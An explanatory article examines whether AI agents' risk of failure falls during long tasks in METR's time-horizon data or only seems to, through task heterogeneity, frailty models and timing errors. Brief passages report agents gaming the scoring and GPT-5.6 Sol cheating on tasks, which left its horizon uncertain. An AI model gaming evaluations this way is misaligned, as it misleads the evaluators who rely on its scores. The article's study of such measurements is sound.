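# Does an AI agent's risk of failure really fall during a long task, or do easy and hard tasks mixed together make it look that way?

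## What do task-length data on AI agents record, and what is a failure hazard?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools such as a command line, without human help. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. The best-known measurements of this pattern come from METR, a research non-profit. METR summarizes each agent's results as a time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

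In 2025 analysts began to study the decline of success with task length using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or how long machines run before they break. They proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Curves fitted in 2026 suggested that success declines more gently than a constant risk would produce. Perhaps agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, or perhaps some tasks are harder than others and mixing them produces the gentler decline. Our ability to tell these explanations apart depends on what METR records about each run, which is less than one might expect.

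### From runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came mainly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Another seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and the remaining 66 were single-step questions that take a person one to 30 seconds. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between formats, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that backtests financial trades run 30 times as fast.

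To get a human time for each task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them. The human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The eight-hour research problems are an exception because people had a fixed amount of time and tried to get as far as they could. Where METR has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

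METR built a larger suite because the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger suite has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task, and that an expert supplied the human time for 29% of the tasks.

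These human times are less certain than a point on a chart suggests. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it concedes that counting a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X would lengthen the measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did count them, and the agents' horizons rose by 28–47%, though the trend over the years hardly changed. Errors that grow with task length could distort the shape of the success curve. Most of the longer tasks in the original suite had expert estimates instead of human timings, and if those estimates were too high, agents would seem to perform better on long tasks than they really do.

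METR then runs each agent on each task several times. The original paper used about eight runs, and the current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores the result. Some tasks produce a graded score, which METR converts to pass or fail using a threshold set at human performance, so partial progress usually counts as a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and re-score them.

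The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues model the probability of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time t, which amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, the steepness of the decline. (This β goes with natural logarithms. Some analysts work in doublings of human time, and their slopes need dividing by 0.69 to be comparable.) The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family, because an agent that can do one crossword can probably do the next.

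The two parameters H and β determine the whole curve. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which under this formula always equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β close to 1. The 80% horizon is therefore mostly another way of expressing the slope, and METR warns against treating the two horizons as independent estimates.

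An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task is about as long as the agent's horizon. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the measurements stand

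By early 2026, agents' time horizons had become too long for the task suite to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses. How the model is fitted has also begun to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent agents' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

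In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, according to the same source, METR declined to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating runs were scored as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they were scored as successes.

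The newest publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

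### Survival curves and hazards

A survival curve S(t) gives the share of a population that is still alive or working at time t. The hazard is the rate of failure at time t among those that have lasted until then. Suppose a factory starts 1,000 machines, and 900 are still running after one day and 810 after two. The hazard is 10% per day on both days, even though fewer machines broke on the second day (90) than on the first (100), because fewer were still running when the second day began. If 855 had still been running after two days, 45 of the 900 would have broken on the second day, and the hazard would have halved to 5%.

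Shrinking the day to an instant gives the general definition,

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve at t. Running the definition backwards, S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du), so survival up to t depends on all the hazard accumulated on the way. The hazard is a rate per hour, and only over a short stretch does it act like a probability: a hazard of 0.35 per hour means a risk of about 0.6% in the next minute.

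Analysts apply this to agents by treating failure as death and the success curve as a survival curve. An agent that completes 36% of four-hour tasks is treated as having a 36% chance of "surviving" four hours of work. Because the success curve averages over many different tasks, the hazard calculated from it is a pooled hazard. It may differ from the within-task hazard, which is the risk of failure an agent faces as it moves through a single task.

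The table lists three curves that recur in the debate, each written so that it passes through 50% at t = H. The last column gives the hazard for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Curve | Success S(t) | Hazard λ(t) | Success at H/4 | Success at 4H | Hazard per hour at 30 min, 2 h and 8 h, if H = 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/H) | (ln 2)/H | 84% | 6% | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2^(−(t/H)^κ) | (κ ln 2/H) · (t/H)^(κ−1) | 74% | 20% | 0.36, 0.21, 0.12 |
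| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1/(1 + (t/H)^β) | (β/t) · (1 − S(t)) | 75% | 25% | 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 |

The exponential curve has a constant hazard, so each additional stretch of length H halves the chance of success. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ equals 1, which gives the exponential curve, and rises if κ is above 1. The value used here, κ = 0.6, is near the values that analysts have fitted to METR's data.

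The log-logistic is METR's curve written as a survival curve. Its hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and first rises and then falls if β is above 1. No value of β makes the hazard constant, so anyone who fits METR's formula will find a falling hazard at long task lengths, whatever the data look like. A fair test of constant risk must therefore include another curve.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves both give lower success rates than the exponential on short tasks and much higher ones on long tasks. They are hard to tell apart because they differ by only one percentage point at a quarter of the horizon and five points at four times the horizon. They differ more clearly at sixteen times the horizon, where the Weibull curve is at 3% and the log-logistic at 10%, but testing an agent with a 12-hour horizon at that length would require 192-hour tasks.

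### Human time, unseen failures and single lengths

In an ordinary survival study, doctors follow each patient and record when the patient dies. METR's data differ in three ways, which cause most of the difficulty in interpreting the hazard.

The time axis is human time, and the fit does not use the agent's running time. METR stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and so take fewer actions. An hour of human time therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of agent steps, and this can change how the risk appears to vary during a task. If an agent had the same small chance of failure at every step, but its number of steps grew only as the 0.6th power of human time,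 its success curve in human time would be a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Its hazard per human minute would fall even though its hazard per step was constant.

Task difficulty for AI systems rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimate how hard each task is for AI systems and find almost no increase between two and 30 minutes, followed by a steady climb. By their estimate, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten.

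METR's dataset also doesn't record when a run failed. Each row holds the agent, the task, the number of the run, the task's human time, and a pass or a fail. A run that went wrong with its first command and a run that broke a nearly finished program are both recorded as a fail. The nearest equivalent in medicine is what statisticians call current status data, where a doctor examines each patient once and notes only whether the disease is present. Statisticians can estimate a survival curve from such data, but only by comparing patients examined at different times and assuming they are otherwise alike.

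That assumption is a large one for tasks, because each task appears at only one length. The eight-hour speed-up problem, for example, isn't also set as separate tasks covering its first hour, its first two hours, and so on. The log-logistic curve in the table, which has a two-hour horizon, falls from 50% at two hours to 36% at four. Under the survival reading, an agent that has got through the first two hours therefore has a 73% chance of getting through the next two, compared with 50% under a constant hazard. But the 50% and the 36% come from different tasks, and nobody checked how agents were doing halfway through the four-hour tasks.

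A falling pooled hazard can be explained in two ways. One is duration dependence, a real decline in the hazard within each task. The agent may run a lower risk late in a task because, for instance, it has by then understood the code, has working tests to check against, or has repaired its early mistakes. The other is heterogeneity, meaning that tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues describe these differences as wide. They can make the pooled hazard fall even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Tasks that are hard for the agent already drop out of the successes at short lengths, so the successes at longer lengths come increasingly from tasks with a low hazard of their own (a low frailty, in the language of survival analysis).

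## Who found a declining hazard, and how firm is the finding?

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, was the first to treat METR's data as survival data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. He was asking what it could mean for an agent to manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when a 16-hour task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row.

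His explanation treats a long task as a chain of subtasks. Suppose a task has N subtasks of equal length, the agent completes each with probability q, independently of the others, and failing any one means failing the whole task. The chance of success is then q^N, which falls exponentially with length. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The subtasks don't have to match real divisions of the work. Treating an hour as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks gives the same predicted chance of success, because the prediction depends only on the total time the work would take a human.

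An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. Its half-life is the human time over which its chance of success halves, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon. An agent that has worked for ten hours without a mistake is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started, which Ord called surprising for something that reasons.

The horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time. At that pace, agents would reach a given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%.

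The evidence for all this was modest, as Ord acknowledged. He fitted exponential curves to METR's charts for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exponential model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figure was 0.25, and Ord attributed the difference to noise. He did not formally compare the curves, and he called for someone to do so.

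People fit a constant hazard less well than agents did. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that the chart may have mixed people of different ability, or that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. By the same logic, he took the exponential fit for agents as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

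### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (2026) published the formal analysis in January, starting from Peto's paradox in cancer biology. Whales have far more cells than people and live longer, yet they don't get correspondingly more cancer, probably because they evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton asked whether larger AI models similarly become more resistant to failure the longer they operate.

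He fitted two curves to each AI model's results on METR's tasks: the logistic that METR uses and a Weibull. He compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that favors a close fit to the data and penalizes extra parameters. As a check, he fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates all the AI models together so that the estimates for those with noisy results also draw on data from the rest.

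The Weibull shape κ was below 1 for every model and for humans. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The human figure agrees with the values Ord had read off the chart, since a Weibull curve through 50% success at 1.5 hours and 20% at 12 hours has a κ of 0.4.

Hamilton found no link between κ and model size. Better models had a longer time scale, which stretched the whole curve to the right but left its shape much the same. He reran the analysis when METR released new data and reported on 3 February that GPT-5 and Claude Opus now had time scales similar to the human one, but that the human κ was still lower.

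The Weibull and logistic curves each fit better for seven of the AI models, and the logistic fit slightly better in the hierarchical model. This doesn't cast doubt on the declining hazard, because a log-logistic curve also has a falling hazard at long task lengths.

### Ord changes his mind

Ord accepted the result within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" after all. He found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse.

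The fourteen estimates below 1 are weaker evidence than fourteen independent findings would be, because the models all attempted the same tasks. Anything about the suite that flattens one model's curve, such as a few eight-hour tasks that happen to be easy for AI, will tend to flatten the others too.

Ord puts the models' κ at about 0.6, with little change over the years, while Hamilton's text gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. Each time the elapsed human time doubles, the hazard falls by 24% if κ is 0.6 but by only 7% if κ is 0.9, which makes it nearly constant.

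Claude Opus 4.5's results puzzled Ord. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two depends only on κ, and a lower κ puts them further apart: the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon at κ = 0.6 and 5% at the human value of 0.37. Ord therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, like humans, but its κ was similar to that of other agents and its time scale was similar to that of humans.

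Ord guessed that the cause was noise, and the estimates are uncertain enough that he could be right. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March may also have contributed. It had made every fitted curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. That would have exaggerated the gap between the two, which Ord was trying to explain.

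### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The choice between the Weibull and the log-logistic matters little near 50% success but a lot at 99%. The table uses the same three curves as before to show the longest task that an agent with a two-hour horizon could do at various success rates.

| Success rate | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
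| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

High reliability is much harder to reach under both of the flatter curves than under Ord's original model. At a seven-month doubling time, the wait for 99% reliability rises from four years in his model to nearly five under this log-logistic curve and six under the Weibull.

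The gap between the two flatter curves depends heavily on the fitted slope. In the table it is a factor of nearly four at 99% and about ten at 99.9%. Hamilton also gives a factor of ten at 99.9%, but Ord, working from Hamilton's results, puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at 1/20 of the log-logistic one. Changing the log-logistic slope from 0.8 to 1.1 would raise the table's factor at 99% to 18.

More data of the present kind will not settle this soon. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart for failures as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of each other, and METR's suite has 228. Even measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, according to METR's January note. An agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a smaller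 set could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect agent. The tasks would also need to be almost free of defects. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Ord and Hamilton both lean towards the Weibull because they find it more plausible, not because it fits the data better. Ord considers it more likely even before looking at the data. Hamilton thinks it describes how agents fail more naturally, and objects that the logistic predicts almost no errors on very short tasks, though even the best systems sometimes fail at trivial ones. Neither treats the matter as settled, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

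### How much of the flatness survives other fits

In its March 2026 note, METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve, including Hamilton's Weibull, curves with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks, and smoothing methods that assume no formula. To compare them, METR removed one family of tasks for each agent, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family.

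A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. The Weibull did about as well as most of the other logistic versions and one of the smoothing methods. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed the advantage of a shared slope, which beat METR's original method on 11 of their 12 measures. This supports Hamilton's observation that the shape of the curve doesn't change much from model to model, and suggests that much of the spread between 0.6 and 0.9 is noise. METR did not include the exponential, so its comparison can't be used to tell how much worse the predictions would be with a constant hazard.

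The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shows how flat a curve is, whatever its formula. A constant hazard gives a ratio of 3.1, and flatter curves give higher ratios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was about 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives a ratio of about 10, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

Much of that flatness comes from a few failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, cutting the ratio between them to about 4. The failures were real, but if an agent fails one trivial task in a hundred for reasons unrelated to length, a survival curve represents this as a high risk in the first minutes that later falls.

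Errors in the human times flatten the curve further because they mix shorter and longer tasks together at each recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Its tentative correction for this noise lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would reduce a ratio of 10 between the two to about 6. For recent models, fitting alternative curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A curve that made both of these maximum changes for Opus 4.6 would give a ratio of about 3, close to that of a constant hazard, but METR reports the two extremes separately, and a single curve may not reach both.

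Whether the hazard falls from the start also depends on the formula used for the curve. A log-logistic hazard rises at first if the curve's slope is above 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, finds slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data but for only one of 20 in the newer release, and gives no margins of error for them. These curves can still be flatter than an exponential, because a log-logistic curve needs a slope of about 1.39 to be as steep as an exponential at the 50% point. In the older data, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had slopes of 1.07 and 1.11.

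Nguyen and Fithian found a plateau between two and 30 minutes. If tasks in that range hardly get harder for AI as they get longer, success hardly falls there, so the pooled hazard drops to almost nothing and then rises once tasks pass 30 minutes, which doesn't match the shape of any Weibull curve.

Outside METR's suite, the results vary. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks made of many repeated steps and found that success rates fell geometrically, as a constant hazard predicts. In the hardest set, one misapplied edit invalidated every later step, so those tasks closely resembled Ord's chain, in which failing any step fails the whole task.

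*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks. A constant hazard would give 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22%. However, average success across the ten models fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. It dropped from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, rather than to about 34%, and was 52% on very long ones.

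### From a flatter curve to agents that overcome problems

Hamilton found that success on METR's suite declines more gently than exponentially as the time tasks take humans increases. For METR's tasks, the direction of this result is fairly secure, but its size is not. He goes beyond this measurement when he says that models "get better over time" and that success comes from "overcoming issues over time". Ord's revised title similarly claims that hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

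The curve doesn't include observations of an agent at two points in the same task. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard appear to decline, but his 2026 post doesn't discuss this. Zhao has since proved that the curve cannot support the claim that an agent's hazard falls during a task.

Hamilton gives a related warning that, in METR's data, a task's difficulty can hardly be separated from how long it takes people, so he writes of "task time/difficulty" throughout his post. If the axis measures difficulty, a falling hazard would describe how failures are spread over easier and harder tasks, not what happens as an agent works.

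Ord's comparison with humans is open to the same doubt. He took the lower human κ to suggest that people correct errors better, "if we think these models are the best fit". But the human curve mixes people of different skill, and according to METR, many of their failures were unrelated to the task. Such failures on short tasks would lower κ even if nobody corrected any errors. Ord also points out that a low κ is not an advantage in itself. For a given 50% horizon, it means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones.

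Hamilton was most cautious about the lack of a link between κ and model size. The weaker models fail so early that their curves are hard to fit, and he wrote, "I don't want to overplay it". Ord had noted a similar regularity in the web version of his half-life paper (2025). Horizons at all success rates can grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls by that factor everywhere along the curve, which leaves its shape unchanged. If κ measured skill at recovering from trouble, one might expect it to have improved along with everything else between 2019 and 2026. Its failure to change while horizons grew a thousandfold could reflect a lasting weakness in how language models work, or a property of the tasks, which were the same for every model.

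## How can mixing easy and hard tasks make the hazard seem to fall?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 long tasks, half easy and half hard. Its hazard is 0.2 per hour throughout every easy task and 2 per hour throughout every hard one, so its risk never changes during a task. Suppose also, for now, that someone watches each run and records when it fails.

In the first hour, the agent fails 432 of the 500 hard tasks but only 91 of the easy ones. After that, most of the runs still going are on easy tasks, and their share keeps growing.

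| Time | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Hard share of survivors | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 1 hour | 409 | 68 | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 335 | 9 | 3% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 225 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.20 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than 80% in four hours, although no task's hazard changes. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable after the first hour.

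The resulting curve is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Its 50% horizon is 54 minutes and its 80% horizon is 13 minutes, compared with 59 and 15 minutes for Sonnet. A Weibull curve fitted through its 50% and 80% points has a κ of 0.81, and one fitted through its 50% and 20% points has a κ of 0.52. Most of the values Hamilton found for leading agents fall between these two values of κ. So a tenfold difference in difficulty between two kinds of task is enough to produce roughly the flatness in METR's data.

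### The average hazard among survivors

The same thing happens with any mixture of constant hazards. Let λ be a task's own hazard, which differs from task to task. A task with hazard λ has a chance e^(−λt) of lasting until time t, so the pooled survival curve is S(t) = E[e^(−λt)], where E is the average over all tasks. The definition of the hazard then gives

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) = E[λ e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

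The pooled hazard is the average hazard among the survivors, so each task counts in proportion to its chance of having lasted until t. At one hour in the example, it is 0.858 × 0.2 + 0.142 × 2 = 0.46.

Differentiating once more shows how fast it falls:

h′(t) = −(E[λ² e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)] − h(t)²) = −Var(λ among survivors at t)

The expression in brackets is the average squared hazard among survivors minus the square of their average hazard, which is the variance of their hazards. A variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard of a mixture of constant hazards can never rise, and it falls as long as the survivors' hazards differ. In the example, the variance is 0.81 at the start, 0.39 at one hour and 0.08 at two hours. The pooled hazard therefore falls steeply at first, then more slowly as easy tasks make up more of the survivors, and it levels off at 0.2, the lowest hazard in the mix.

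If the tasks' own hazards also change with time, the pooled hazard changes at the average rate of change of the survivors' hazards, minus the variance of those hazards. It can therefore fall while the hazard within every task rises. If every hazard in the example initially rose by 0.5 per hour each hour, the pooled hazard would still initially fall by 0.31 per hour each hour.

### Aircraft, mortality and frailty

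Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, described this effect in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. When he pooled the times between failures, the systems seemed to become less likely to fail the longer they had been running. But the hazard for each airplane was constant, and some airplanes had higher hazards than others.

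Demographers met the same problem with human lifespans. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979), James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard defined frailty as a fixed number that multiplies a person's risk of death at every age. Frail people tend to die earlier, so those who reach old age tend to be less frail, and a generation's death rate rises more slowly with age than each person's risk does. In *Heterogeneity's ruses* (1985), Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin collected further cases, including released prisoners, who return to crime at a rate that falls with time since release. Each prisoner may be gradually reforming, but the rate would also fall if some had reformed for good and the others had a constant risk of reoffending.

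Zhao applies the idea to agents by treating a task's difficulty as its frailty, which every run of the task shares. The hazard of a task is then Zλ, where Z is its frailty, averaging 1 across tasks, and λ is the hazard of a task of average frailty. A common choice is to let Z follow a gamma distribution with variance θ, because the pooled curve then has a simple form:

S(t) = (1 + θλt)^(−1/θ) and h(t) = λ / (1 + θλt)

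If θ is 0, all tasks are equally hard and the pooled hazard stays at λ. The larger θ is, the sooner the pooled hazard falls. If θ is 1, the success curve is 1/(1 + λt), which is METR's formula with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/λ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope was close to 1, so a model with a constant hazard within each task and θ near 1 would fit its published horizons about as well as METR's curve does.

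With θ equal to 1, a tenth of tasks have less than about a tenth of the average hazard, and another tenth have more than 2.3 times the average. Agents' actual results vary at least this widely from task to task. At an agent's 50% horizon, this version of the model spreads the chances of success on different tasks evenly between 0% and 100%. With six runs per task, the agent would pass every run on about one task in seven and fail every run on another one in seven. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every run on about another third.

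### From surviving runs to tasks of different lengths

In METR's data no run drops out partway, and the hard tasks count at every length, so the mixing works by averaging instead.

If easy and hard tasks each make up half of the suite at every length, the agent in the example would pass 82% of the easy one-hour tasks and 14% of the hard ones, for an average of 48%. At four hours, it would pass 45% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 22%. These averages match the surviving shares in the table because both calculations average e^(−λt) over the same mix of tasks. An analyst who assumed one constant hazard for all tasks and estimated it from the one-hour results would expect a pass rate of only 5% at four hours, and might attribute the higher actual rate to the agent getting safer as it goes on.

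Ord raised this effect in his 2025 footnote, suggesting that some tasks may be "inherently easier than others per unit time". He added that the hazard could then be constant for every task without appearing constant in the aggregate. He had worked out the mathematics in a 2023 paper on the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have already lasted.

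METR's tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether an early mistake is likely to be irreversible. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points below what the task's length would predict, and the ratings explained a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly.

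Frailty also depends on the agent. METR reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run on one version of the hidden-function problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 83% of its runs.

### Errors in human times

An error in a task's recorded human time affects the curve in the same way as a difference in difficulty. Suppose METR records a task as taking two hours when it takes skilled people four. An agent with a hazard of 0.2 per hour then faces four hours of risk on a task counted as two hours long, so its hazard appears to be 0.4 per hour. The error multiplies the hazard, as a frailty does. Even if all tasks had the same constant hazard per hour of true human time, such errors would make the pooled hazard fall.

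METR estimates that the errors in recorded task times have a standard deviation, in natural log units, of 0.78 for one person's timing and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. If the true times scatter log-normally around the recorded ones and the hazard is constant, a rough calculation shows that single-timing errors would lower κ from 1 to about 0.88, and expert-estimate errors would lower it to about 0.80. Averaging four successful timings halves the standard deviation and leaves κ at about 0.96. These errors could therefore explain part of the gap between a constant hazard and the κ of about 0.6 that Ord gives for agents, but not all of it.

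To correct for these errors, METR adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons with no error. For the Weibull curve fitted to Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Those changes imply that κ rises from about 0.50 to 0.66. On METR's private tasks alone, it rises from about 0.55 to 0.74. In both cases the corrected hazard is closer to constant but still falls. METR warns against relying on the exact figures because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

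METR expects most of the recorded times for the longest tasks to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if its recorded time is too high. When METR counted every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent agents' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, which suggests that these overestimates explain only a small part of the long horizons.

Other errors make the curve steeper. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than the work they contain. An agent's success then holds up well over the first few recorded minutes and drops faster afterwards, which could be part of the reason why Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase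 in difficulty between two and 30 minutes. (Errors in human times also affect estimates based on repeated runs.)

### A suite whose make-up changes with length

The calculations so far assume the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. But METR's suite has single-step questions at the short end, general software tasks of a minute or more, and machine-learning research problems only at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues note that success drops abruptly between the first two groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the single-step questions, 58% of the general software tasks and 4% of the research problems.

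If the mix of easy and hard tasks changes with task length, the hazard can seem to fall faster or more slowly than it would with a fixed mix. If the share of easy tasks in the two-group example rose from 50% at one hour to 70% at four hours, the agent would pass 31% of the four-hour tasks instead of 22%, and the hazard would seem to fall faster. If the share fell to 30%, the agent would pass only 13%, and the hazard would seem to fall more slowly.

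A few long tasks of a kind that suited Opus 4.6 flattened its success curve by raising its success rate at the long end. The agent passed every run on three of the eight-hour research problems and 86% of runs on a fourth, whereas Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% on each of the four. When METR excluded its public tasks, which include all the research problems in the newer suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop almost entirely to removing the research problems.

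The research problems steepened the curve for earlier agents, which nearly always failed them. Messiness also steepens the curve, because longer tasks tend to be messier and very few short tasks have a high messiness score. Changes in the mix of tasks may therefore hide some of the flattening that differences in difficulty would otherwise cause.

### What the human κ measures

Mixing could also help explain the human κ of 0.37, which Hamilton read as a sign of better error correction. The human curve averages over differences between people as well as between tasks, while each agent's curve describes one AI model.

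Kwa and colleagues say that the people's skills "vary significantly" and that METR matched them to tasks imperfectly. Some failed because they lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons. METR's payment scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The people's 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. One might expect it to be around eight hours, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

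Early quitting makes the success rate fall less steeply as tasks get longer. A contractor who gives up after ten minutes fails the task whether it would have taken an hour or a day. If a fixed share of contractors did this at every task length, quitting would lower the success rate on short tasks but would not lower it any further on long ones.

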